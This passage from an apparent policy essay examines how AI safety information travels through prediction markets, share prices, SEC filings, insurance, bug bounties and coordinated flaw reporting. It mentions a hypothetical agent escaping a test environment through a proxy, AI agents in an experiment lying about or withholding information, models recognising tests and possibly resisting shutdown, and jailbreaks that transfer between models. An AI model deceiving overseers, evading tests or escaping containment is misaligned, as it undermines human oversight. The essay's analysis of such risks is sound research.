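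Claims that insider betting on OpenAI was widespread rest on inference. Anyone can trace transactions on the platform Polymarket, but traders use pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, identified 77 suspicious positions on events at OpenAI, held in 60 wallets (accounts that hold digital currency). Thirteen new wallets bet over $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its browser. Another new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023. Neither Tech Times nor Semafor connects the dismissed employee to any of these wallets.

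Timing alone can't prove that a trader had inside information. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, which it did on the 11th with GPT-5.2. The account holders may have had a source, but anyone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed wins will also find some that were lucky.

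A study of bets on US military operations had the same difficulty. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit, looked for wallets whose owners had quickly bet at least $2,500 on outcomes with odds of 35% or less. The Insider's *Более 150 кошельков на сервисе ставок на предсказания Polymarket*, citing Reuters, reports the group's conclusion that the owners of 152 of these wallets had probably used secret information. The group conceded that luck could explain some of the pattern. Its method also missed a soldier because he had bought his contracts gradually. Prosecutors have charged him with insider betting, and he has pleaded not guilty.

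The reported bets on OpenAI were about launches and leadership, not safety findings. If insiders placed them, private knowledge reached the market early, but mostly by hours or days, and OpenAI was going to announce its launches anyway. Alder's near miss is a harder case because Alder may never announce it.

### The people who know most may not trade

Kalshi's contract on safety pauses bars anyone who holds "material, non-public information" about the question from trading. Alder's tester would break that rule, and probably her employment contract. She might also face prosecution. ABC News reports that in May 2026 US authorities charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million from Polymarket bets based on inside information about Google searches.

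A pseudonym may not protect her for long. Kalshi's investigators check suspicious bettors against employment records and social media. The US regulator of these markets has also tightened its reporting system. The National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* describes a November 2026 rule that comes with guidance on information that identifies traders.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets are a useful signal. Galanis cites supporting evidence from a study of real prediction markets by Bossaerts and colleagues. Informed traders were a small minority, but the markets that included them forecast better. An effective ban on insider trading leaves a price that reflects little beyond public information, which a regulator could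 get by reading the news. If the ban works badly, the price depends on the employees most willing to break rules.

Legalising bets by insiders would create other problems. A trader profits by buying before others learn what she knows, so she has a reason to keep it secret until she has finished buying. The AI agents in Galanis's experiment behaved somewhat like this. They often withheld their information or lied about it, and their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes. An employee who could profit from a failure might also be slower to prevent it.

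Even a price that reflected everything insiders knew would not show the cause. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). The traders might have heard about a dangerous test result, expected a government order, or just been reacting to the news. The article drew a lesson for investors in chips and data centres. Like Hayek's buyers of tin, these investors can act without knowing the cause, but an engineer at another developer can't.

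People who might misuse the information can also see the price. According to The Insider, automated traders and wealthy bettors copied suspicious bets shortly before US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and one of the study's leaders thought it naive to assume that foreign intelligence services weren't watching. A sudden rise in the price of a contract about one developer's safeguards would suggest to an attacker which safeguards to examine, though it wouldn't show how to get past them.

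### Internal markets and conditional questions

A developer could avoid the ban on insiders by running a subsidised market for its own staff. A hundred questions that each start at 10%, with b = 100, would cost the developer at most about $23,000. It could let employees trade under pseudonyms and pay winners in small prizes, so that nobody had much to gain from causing an incident. Evidence from Google and Ford suggests that such a market might forecast reasonably well with few traders. The market would help most where many employees have weak suspicions that none of them would report.

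The company would still own the prices. Managers who dislike an answer can close the market or stop asking the question, and a law requiring them to send the prices to a regulator would give them more reason to do either. An auditor could choose the questions and see the prices directly, but the market would then be one of the auditor's tools. Pseudonyms also do little to hide traders' identities when only two people have read the relevant log.

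Conditional questions are meant to help a company choose a remedy as well as estimate a risk. Hanson has long proposed markets that forecast what will happen if someone makes a particular decision. Alder could open one contract on whether an agent will escape within 90 days if the company replaces the proxy, and another on the same question if the company keeps the proxy. It would cancel all trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met. Comparing the two prices should show whether the replacement is worthwhile.

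The comparison can mislead because Alder won't choose at random whether to replace the proxy. Suppose its agent is equally likely to be restless or calm. A restless agent has a 40% chance of escaping through the old proxy and a 20% chance with a new one. For a calm agent, the chances are 10% and 5%. Replacing the proxy halves the risk in both cases. But if traders expect Alder to replace it only after finding that the agent is restless, the contract for a new proxy will trade at 20% and the one for the old proxy at 10%. A reader who took these prices at face value would conclude that the new proxy doubles the risk. Alder could prevent this by making some of its decisions at random, but few companies would accept that for a serious risk. Somebody also has to think of the question first, and nobody at Alder had any reason to ask about the proxy until the tester read her log.

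## Share prices and insurance premiums as carriers of safety information

Traders in a prediction market can only answer questions that somebody has asked, but a share price can reflect many dangers at once. If Alder were listed on a stock exchange, anyone who expected it to lose money, for whatever reason, could sell its shares. An insurance premium also reflects many dangers, because the insurer has to estimate everything it might have to pay for.

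### The Challenger accident

The best-known evidence that share prices can locate a fault comes from the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines that day's trading in the four main companies that had built or serviced the shuttle.

| Company | Role | Share of its sales that came from NASA | Initial fall in its shares | Change over the whole day |
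|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | 6.0%, with no recovery | −11.86% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 8.5% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | 6.1% | −2.48% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 5.1% | −2.14% |

The explosion happened at 11:39 a.m. By 11:52, there were so many sell orders for Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares for 52 minutes. The other three companies' shares kept trading and recovered much of their losses. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed Thiokol's booster seals, which had lost their springiness in the cold.

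Thiokol did more of its business with NASA than the other firms did, but Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5% in its share price. The company lost about $200 million in market value. They roughly estimate that the accident eventually cost it about the same amount, mostly in lost profits from a later NASA contract that it gave up bidding for.

Maloney and Mulherin could not work out how investors knew that Thiokol was at fault. Records show no trades by Thiokol's senior insiders that day, though the engineers who knew about the seals did not have to report their trades. Nobody seems to have made much money. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided losses of only about $114,000. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the end of the day would have made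 0.5%, less than the rise in the Dow Jones index. Investors may also have been lucky, since a random guess among four companies is right a quarter of the time. But Maloney and Mulherin cite earlier research on airline crashes in which investors also seemed good at identifying who was at fault.

The prices before the launch matter more for preventing accidents. A NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985, and Thiokol had asked for help with them at an engineering conference three months before the accident. On the morning of the launch, its own engineers recommended postponing it. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that any of this had affected the share price. Nobody had sold Thiokol shares short (a bet that the price will fall) that morning, and the price was slightly up.

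Thiokol's share price would have been a poor warning even if every investor had known about the risk. The disaster took about 12% off the company's value, so if investors had put the chance of a disaster that morning at 10%, the shares should have fallen by about 1.2%. The standard deviation of Thiokol's daily returns was 1.86%, so a fall of that size would have looked like an ordinary bad day, even though a 10% chance of killing the crew should have stopped the launch.

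The signal would be even weaker at a large AI developer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at over $1 trillion. A finding that would cost it $200 million, as much as the Challenger accident cost Thiokol, would justify a 0.02% fall in its share price.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Investors can react to private knowledge only if someone trades on it or the company publishes it. US law requires a company to file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. After that, it must file annual reports, and a notice called Form 8-K when certain important events happen in between. Much of what it must disclose depends on whether a fact is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether an event that may never happen is material, courts consider both its probability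 and its likely size relative to the whole company.

The closest existing model for reporting AI incidents is a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets. It requires a listed company to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a similar item for AI incidents and a permanent section on AI risks in annual reports. They also want to reverse changes made in 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting, since a developer that stays private has no duty to disclose anything to investors at large.

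Investors can sue a company that misleads them. *Informational Efficiency in the Context of Securities Litigation* describes the presumption the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* that, in an efficient market, a share's price reflects all public, material information, including false statements. An investor who bought at that price therefore doesn't have to show that she read the false statement. The threat of such lawsuits is a strong reason not to publish lies, but it doesn't push Alder to disclose a log it has never mentioned. US law contains no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as it arises.

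The log probably isn't material anyway. Suppose it shows that the yearly chance of an accident costing $10 billion is 0.1 percentage points higher than anyone thought. The expected harm rises by $10 million a year. If Alder is worth $500 billion, that is 0.002% of its value, even if Alder had to pay for all the damage. In practice, people outside the company would bear much of the cost, and their losses affect investors only if they lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Conversely, losing a big customer may be highly material but endanger nobody.

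Filings do contain a growing number of general warnings about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, but many of the passages were generic or gave no detail about how the company was responding. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that S&P 500 companies increasingly mention AI in the risk factors section of their filings. Companies have good reason to word these warnings broadly, because doing so makes it harder for investors who lose money to claim they weren't warned.

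### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It aims to list on Nasdaq. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages for its risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

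Some of these pages concern real incidents. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets, with a few successes, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can happen when models act with a high degree of autonomy. But an investor who followed the news would have learned little from the first example, because Anthropic had published its own account of the hacking campaign a year earlier.

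Most of the safety warnings in Anthropic's filing concern what could happen, such as its models resisting being shut down or passing on hard-to-detect flaws to their successors. In one of the more informative passages, which was already in the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said that models may recognise when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Investors can learn from this that a safeguard is weak, but it lacks the details an engineer would need, such as which tests failed, on which model and how often. The draft also gave no figure for spending on safety research.

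Anthropic is more specific about its legal and financial position. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company discloses an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Securities law is best at bringing out facts like these because they have a price.

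Anthropic describes danger to the public mainly as a danger to its business. Boston 25 News quotes its warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could harm Anthropic even if its own models were not involved. The warning fairly describes what investors could lose, but the same risk gives developers a reason to keep incidents quiet, since much of the loss comes from other people finding out.

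Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger considerably, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling its models as a routine problem. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Both can be right, because the warning is extraordinary but general, and it leaves out the findings behind it. No official has checked the safety claims, and according to the cover page, the SEC does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

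Even shareholders who learned of a danger at Anthropic would have limited power to act on it. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other investors can't outvote it, and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the directors. Dissatisfied investors can sell their shares, which lowers the price.

### How an insurer learns what it is covering

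An insurer has its own money at stake and can refuse to sell a policy until the customer answers its questions. Before covering Alder, it would send a questionnaire asking, for example, whether Alder runs its agents in closed environments and who reads the logs. If Alder lies about something important, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay a claim. This makes the answers more believable than a press release, but they cover only what the insurer thought to ask.

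An inspector can find things the insurer didn't know to ask about. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that insurers funded Lloyd's Register in the nineteenth century to find out which ships were likely to sink, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test whether new electrical devices would burn buildings down. Neely argues from these cases that markets build the safety record first and regulators later write it into law.

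Insurers also hear about events after they have sold a policy. Many liability policies allow or require the customer to give notice of an event that might lead to a claim, so an insurer could learn of a near miss. An insurer that covered both Alder and Birch might then notice the match. But Alder would have to weigh the protection it gets from giving notice against a higher premium next year, and it might well not report an event that harmed nobody.

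Outsiders would learn little from the premium itself because, unlike a share price, it is normally private between the company and its insurer. It mainly affects Alder's managers, who can see in their own budget that closing the proxy would save money.

Premiums can reflect the dangers of an AI system only if the insurer covers them. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI with cyber risk. Ordinary policies at first covered cyber losses without mentioning them. Insurers then excluded those losses, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew up. In 2026 insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI while also selling policies specifically for AI risks. Only insurers that explicitly cover AI have to find out how dangerous a customer's systems are. The others either exclude AI losses, and so don't need to know, or cover them without having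 thought about them, and so don't ask.

### What a policy limit hides

Even that insurer cares only about losses up to the limit of the policy, the most it will ever pay. The fair premium, before the insurer adds its costs and profit, is the payout it expects. For a single possible accident,

fair premium = yearly chance of the accident × (the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller)

If the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident rises by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss rises by $10 million a year. The premium rises by much less if the policy limit is low.

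| Policy limit | Rise in the fair premium | Part of the extra expected loss that the premium misses |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | 99.5% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 90% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | None |

With a $50 million limit, the same rise in the chance of a $50 million accident would also add $50,000. The premium therefore rises by the same amount whether the accident would ruin one customer or do 200 times as much damage. The limit also caps what the insurer will spend on investigating risks. If discovering the extra risk lets it charge only $50,000 more, it won't pay for a team of engineers to spend two months inside Alder. It gains more from studying frequent, moderate losses.

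A law could require developers to buy much more insurance, but insurers might not be able to provide it. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could gain expertise over time, but a shortage of capital is harder to fix and is greatest for the most serious accidents.

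### Nuclear inspections and insurance

US nuclear power shows that insurance can support the flow of safety information even when the worst accident would cost more than any policy covers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and rate each plant. The detailed findings stay confidential, but the plant operators' mutual insurer has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums.

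The inspectors tell the plant what is wrong in enough detail to fix it, so the premium doesn't have to convey that information. The insurer needs only a rating. Like the scores of the old credit agencies, the rating omits the context behind it, but the people who need that context already have it. The premium gives managers a financial reason to act on the inspectors' advice. Mutual ownership also helps, because every operator pays when another has an accident and so has a reason to want strict inspections.

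AI developers could copy parts of this. They too would suffer from a disaster at a competitor, as Anthropic tells its investors. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and ran similar equipment, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers in. Alder and Birch compete for the same customers with secret methods, and neither would welcome the other's staff. A government regulator can also shut down nuclear plants, so ignoring a bad rating is riskier for them than if the only penalty were a higher premium.

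## Buying reports of flaws: commercial buyers compared with a public coordinator

A report of a flaw describes the cause of a danger, which share prices and insurance premiums leave out. Some buyers of these reports are the software's makers, who pay rewards known as bug bounties. Others are independent firms, which appeared in the early 2000s and pass the information on to paying subscribers. A finder can also report a flaw, unpaid, to a public coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University has run since 1988 with US government funding. It contacts the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then warns everyone.

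*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) presents a model in which users are usually worse off with a commercial buyer than with a public coordinator that pays no rewards, even though rewards should bring in more reports.

### The model

The model has one flaw and four participants. A finder looks for the flaw and never misuses it. An attacker looks for the same flaw to exploit it. Users run the software and differ in how much they would lose in an attack. An intermediary receives the finder's report and decides whom to warn.

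The finder and the attacker each choose how hard to look. Let a be the chance that the finder would discover the flaw during the software's life if she were the only one looking, and let b be the same chance for the attacker. Both would discover it with probability ab, and each comes first in half of those cases. So

chance that the finder is first = a − ab/2

chance that the attacker is first = b − ab/2

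Looking for the flaw costs the finder Ma² and the attacker Mb², so each increase in the chance of finding it costs more than the last. A user of type θ loses θ² in an attack, and the attacker gains θ. The figures below use the values from Kannan and Telang's graphs, with M equal to 6 and users' types spread evenly from 0 to 10. An attack on everyone costs users 33.3 on average and earns the attacker 5 per user. The initial assumption is that nobody finds the flaw without looking for it.

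A coordinator that doesn't pay for reports gives the finder no reason to look, so a = 0. The attacker chooses b to maximise 5b − 6b², which gives b = 5/12. Users face a 42% chance of an attack and lose 13.9 on average.

A commercial firm that maximises its profit pays the finder 7.9 if she reports the flaw first. She now looks hard (a = 56%). The attacker expects to lose the race more often, so he looks less (b = 30%), and his chance of coming first falls from 42% to 22%. But the firm warns only its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, which exposes everyone else. Users' losses have three parts:

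- 7.2 from attackers who find the flaw first, in which case the firm can't warn anyone in time;
- 4.7 from attacks on non-subscribers after a leak;
- 7.1 in subscription fees.

They add up to 19.0, over a third more than under the coordinator that pays nothing.

| Intermediary | Reward to the finder | Chance that the finder is first | Chance that the attacker is first | Users' losses, including fees | Damage from attacks plus rewards |
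|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coordinator that pays nothing | 0 | 0% | 42% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Firm that leaks | 7.9 | 48% | 22% | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Firm that may not leak | 1.7 | 9% | 37% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Public body that pays finders and warns everyone | 6.4 | 38% | 25% | 8.4 | 10.8 |

The last column excludes fees, which only move money from users to the firm, and includes the intermediary's spending on rewards. The leaking firm still does worst. The best arrangement is a public body that pays finders and warns everyone for free. Its users lose 8.4, and taxpayers would cover another 2.4 in rewards.

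### Why the firm leaks

People subscribe to avoid attacks. If the firm leaks every flaw it buys, a subscription protects against all of those flaws, which in this case removes a 48% chance of being attacked. The firm earns most by selling to the third of users with the most to lose. The user in that group with the least to lose would lose about 44 in an attack, so the firm can charge 48% of that, or 21.

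Suppose the firm stops leaking but changes nothing else. A subscription then helps only if the attacker would later have found the same flaw himself, which has a probability of ab/2, or about 8%. The highest fee that the same users would pay falls from 21 to less than 4, and the firm's expected income falls from 7.1 to 1.2. That wouldn't cover the rewards, which cost the firm 3.8 on average.

A firm that obeys a ban on leaking therefore cuts its reward from 7.9 to 1.7. The finder then searches much less, and the attacker finds the flaw first in 37% of cases instead of 22%. Users are still better off than under the leaking firm, and slightly better off than under the unpaid coordinator. But most of the extra searching disappears, because the firm was paying for it with money it earned from the threat of leaks.

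Even this small advantage disappears if people often find flaws by accident, as Alder's tester did. With the same numbers, the unpaid coordinator starts to do better than the law-abiding firm once the finder and the attacker each have about a 12% chance of discovering the flaw without effort. The coordinator passes on such reports free, while the firm charges for them.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that there is only one commercial buyer. Kannan and Telang defend this by arguing that a report costs a firm the same however many customers read it, so the largest firm can undercut the rest. Another is that the firm faces no legal liability for a leak, which they describe as the position in US law at the time. A third is that leaks help only attackers. In practice, some non-subscribers would read the leaked details and protect themselves, though Kannan and Telang expect their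 main results to hold even then.

In the model, the finder also doesn't care what happens to her report. Real researchers might refuse to sell to a firm with a record of leaking, which could deter leaks without any law. The software's maker also has almost no role in the model. If the maker can repair every copy within hours, neither a warning to subscribers nor a leak is worth much.

### What happened to flaws that commercial firms bought

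Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used records of real attacks to test the worry about leaks. They started with the 13,249 flaws that a US government database published in 2006 and 2007. Two commercial buyers, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, were the first to report 345 of them. The researchers matched the flaws to 2.4 billion alerts from the clients of SecureWorks, a company that monitors networks for intrusions. They could track whether attackers exploited 1,252 of the flaws, and found that attackers had exploited 153 of those.

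| Outcome | Flaws that came through a commercial buyer, compared with the rest | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited at any time in the study | Odds 23% lower | None: could easily be chance |
| Exploited within a month | Odds 49% lower | Weak at best |
| Exploited within a week | Odds 74% lower | Weak (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Number of alerts per day | 28% fewer | Strong (significant at the 1% level) |

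The estimates allow for differences in the flaws' type and severity and in whether a repair was available. The first-week estimate is striking but rests on only 39 exploited flaws. The fall in alerts is better supported because it comes from daily counts for 343 flaws.

If the two firms had routinely leaked what they bought, attackers should have exploited those flaws more often or sooner, and there is no sign that they did. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the model, at least for these two firms in these two years. It doesn't show that the market caused the difference. Ransbotham and colleagues point out that many flaws become known outside the market only because someone has already attacked them, so these flaws would attract more alerts even if commercial buyers did no good. The study also compared individual flaws, whereas Kannan and Telang compared whole systems, including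 the fees that users pay.

One result suggests that information about flaws can leak unintentionally. Security companies protect customers with signatures, which are patterns that identify an attack in network traffic. The odds of exploitation were about three times as high for flaws that already had a signature on the day of publication. Ransbotham and colleagues suggest that attackers study the signatures to learn how the flaws work. Companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use, which would produce the same correlation.

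The market has since changed in a way that the model left out. According to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021), the private brokers of 2005 have turned into firms such as Zerodium that buy exploits, meaning working methods of attack. A buyer of exploits may have customers who want the flaw to stay open and who lose what they paid for if the software's maker hears about it.

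### How much a public coordinator can handle

Kannan and Telang leave out the coordinator's running costs. Sridhar and colleagues show how much work coordination takes, using the dates, recipients and case numbers of 434,000 emails that passed through CERT/CC. CERT/CC keeps the contents of the emails confidential so that companies will keep cooperating. A single case in 2014 took more than 27,000 emails. In the first year of a case, each additional company whose products had the flaw raised the number of emails by about 20%. Staff do most of this work by hand.

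Until 2006, CERT/CC tried to document every known flaw. It then became selective, while the number of published flaws kept growing, from 6,449 in 2016 to 14,688 in 2017. CERT/CC coordinated 5.8% of the flaws published in 2012 and 0.2% of those published in 2019. It prioritizes flaws that affect several companies or critical infrastructure, and industries that are new to handling reports. By 2019, each additional affected company raised the odds that CERT/CC would take a case by about 25%.

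These priorities suit AI developers fairly well, since their industry is new to this and their models often share flaws. They also mean a reporter can't assume CERT/CC will act. If a public body began paying for reports, as the model implies it should, it would receive more of them and need more people to check them.

### Bounties paid by the developer

In a bug bounty, the company that made the product buys reports directly, without an intermediary. It publishes rules and a price list, and pays the first person to send it a valid report. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model this arrangement in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*. As in Telang's earlier model, a reward makes it more likely that an honest finder discovers a serious flaw before an attacker does. It also gives the company control over publication, because the finder gets paid only if she reports privately and follows the rules.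 Secrecy protects users while engineers repair the flaw, but it also keeps them unaware of the danger until the repair is finished. A company that repairs slowly therefore gains the most from the finder's silence.

Gal-Or and colleagues also find that, in their model, a company with a bounty scheme releases its product earlier, because each extra week of testing before release is worth less to it. They caution that this holds only under the model's conditions, and advise companies to run bounties alongside thorough internal testing. For an AI developer, the effect would matter most for dangers that cause harm before any outsider can report them.

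Google's records give the best evidence on whether higher rewards bring better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google employees, compares the six months after the change with the 18 months before, using data on 957 confirmed flaws from 487 researchers. Google received reports of about 13 more flaws a month, a rise of roughly 37%, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that the higher rewards caused the increase. The increase in high-value flaws was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to more serious targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined.

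Google may have drawn some of those newcomers away from other companies, since Wang and colleagues see signs that companies compete for the same skilled people. They also suggest that people may have found nearly all the easy flaws but not the hard ones. This fits Kannan and Telang's finding that a reward is worth less when flaws take little effort to find. Developers probably don't need to pay for jailbreaks that users post on social media for fun, but they may have to pay well for an attack that takes an expert two months to work out.

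Rewards also attract worthless reports. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed flaw, and Gal-Or and colleagues warn that partly automated submissions can raise the cost of sorting good reports from bad. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) examines what happens to companies' profits when bounty platforms make spam harder to submit. It also cites the decision to end the bounty for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, in January 2026.

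Many AI companies have not said whether they want reports about their models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 46, about one in six, actively address AI flaws. The most common approach was to leave an older security policy unchanged. Some of the 46 accept reports about AI through a separate channel but don't pay for them.

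Outside researchers can test only the systems they have access to. A bounty may bring in jailbreaks of a released model, but not reports of a dangerous capability in an unreleased one. Nobody outside Alder could have seen its agent use the proxy either, because the agent was running in a closed test environment. But if other companies run the same proxy software, a researcher could find the fault on their systems and report it to the proxy's maker or to CERT/CC, without ever learning what it had to do with AI.

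### Flaws that several models share

An ordinary bounty also works poorly for flaws that transfer, where an attack on one model works on others too. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe this as common among similar systems. Suppose a new jailbreak works on both Alder's model and Birch's. The finder reports it to Alder, which pays her and repairs its own model, but nobody tells Birch. Attackers who notice that the jailbreak has stopped working on Alder's model then have good reason to try it on Birch's.

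In Kannan and Telang's terms, Alder is a buyer whose only subscriber is itself. It can benefit without leaking anything, because an attack on Birch may send customers to Alder. It also has less reason to pay for a report of a shared flaw than the industry as a whole does. Suppose five developers would each lose $40,000 to an attack that takes $100,000 of an expert's time to find. Together they would save $200,000, so the search is worthwhile, but no single developer would pay enough to fund it. The expert could try to collect a reward from all five, but she would have to find five channels, fill in five forms and comply with five sets of rules about whom else she may tell.

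The existing channels for reporting flaws are awkward to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 questions, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 channels let reporters stay anonymous. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it, which developers need to know to fix the flaw. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw.

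### The 2025 proposal and what has followed

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies copy three practices from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure schemes at every developer, and legal protection for outside researchers. The proposal came from 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy.

A standard report would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which of the developer's policies it violates. A conventional software flaw usually behaves the same way on every attempt, but a model may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next time, so the report should also state how often the bad output appears. The rate makes the finding hard information, because a developer can check it by running the same prompts.

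Longpre and Appel describe a central Disclosure Coordination Center that would work out who needs each report, which could include developers, companies that host models, makers of apps and government agencies. It would also set a delay before publication and decide on requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds a way to route the reports, in which recipients subscribe to labels. In its example, Meta would receive every report tagged with the name of its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency would receive every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

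Such a center would resemble Kannan and Telang's public coordinator more than their paying public body, because the proposal asks developers, not the center, to pay bounties. Under their model, an unpaid center would work well for flaws that people find anyway and less well for those that take long, deliberate searching. Kannan and Telang thought that public recognition might partly replace payment, and a center could offer recognition at little expense by naming the finder when it publishes.

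Longpre and colleagues have now built the reporting form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. It has up to 30 questions, six of them compulsory, and shows reporters only those that apply to their case. It then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can keep the file or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. A demonstration version is online, and several of the organisations have committed to connect their own systems to it.

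FLARE-AI routes reports but does little else that a coordinator does. It stores no reports, so attackers have no central file to steal, but no staff member can notice when two reports describe the same fault. Nobody checks a report before it goes out, sets a publication date or follows up with a developer that doesn't reply, though a coordinator such as CERT/CC may do so if it receives the report and accepts the case. The project's developers have tested it with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found earlier. Later research will need to test whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

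Wider distribution also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the repair, sending it to 30 of them creates a 26% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99³⁰). That risk may be worth taking for a flaw that affects most of the recipients, but not for one that affects a single developer. A coordinator with staff could distinguish these cases better than one that relies on a form.

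### Legal protection for outside researchers

Testing a model without permission may break its terms of service, which often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. A developer that reads these terms broadly could take legal action against a researcher for the work that revealed a flaw. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbor, a legal promise not to punish good-faith reporting or use it against the reporter. The developer would publish rules for testing and commit not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken them. Their proposal includes wording that developers can adopt.

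The developer would still write the rules, and narrow rules could leave much useful research unprotected. Current bounty schemes often cover only security flaws. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has found a safety flaw rather than a security flaw, and may get neither the reward nor the promised protection.

A developer also cannot waive the criminal law. The clearest case is a model that generates sexual images of children, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime whatever the researcher's purpose. Few of the 12 channels in the FLARE-AI survey warned reporters about this. FLARE-AI has reporters say at the start whether a report involves such images, and directs those reports to the appropriate authorities without accepting the material.

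In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still listed safe harbor among the things policymakers needed to provide. Even a promise from Birch to outside researchers wouldn't help its own contractor, because his contract would still forbid him to talk.

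## Confidential reporting to a neutral body

Birch's contractor and Alder's tester might tell a neutral body what they would not tell a regulator, because a regulator can punish companies. If Alder reports that its agent left a test environment, the regulator may help other companies fix the same flaw, but it may also fine Alder or delay its next model. A neutral body cannot punish them, so companies and their employees risk less by speaking openly to it.

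Frankness matters most for soft information, such as the tester's impression of the agent, because the receiver has to consider whether the reporter has a reason to distort it.

### What an interested party can credibly say

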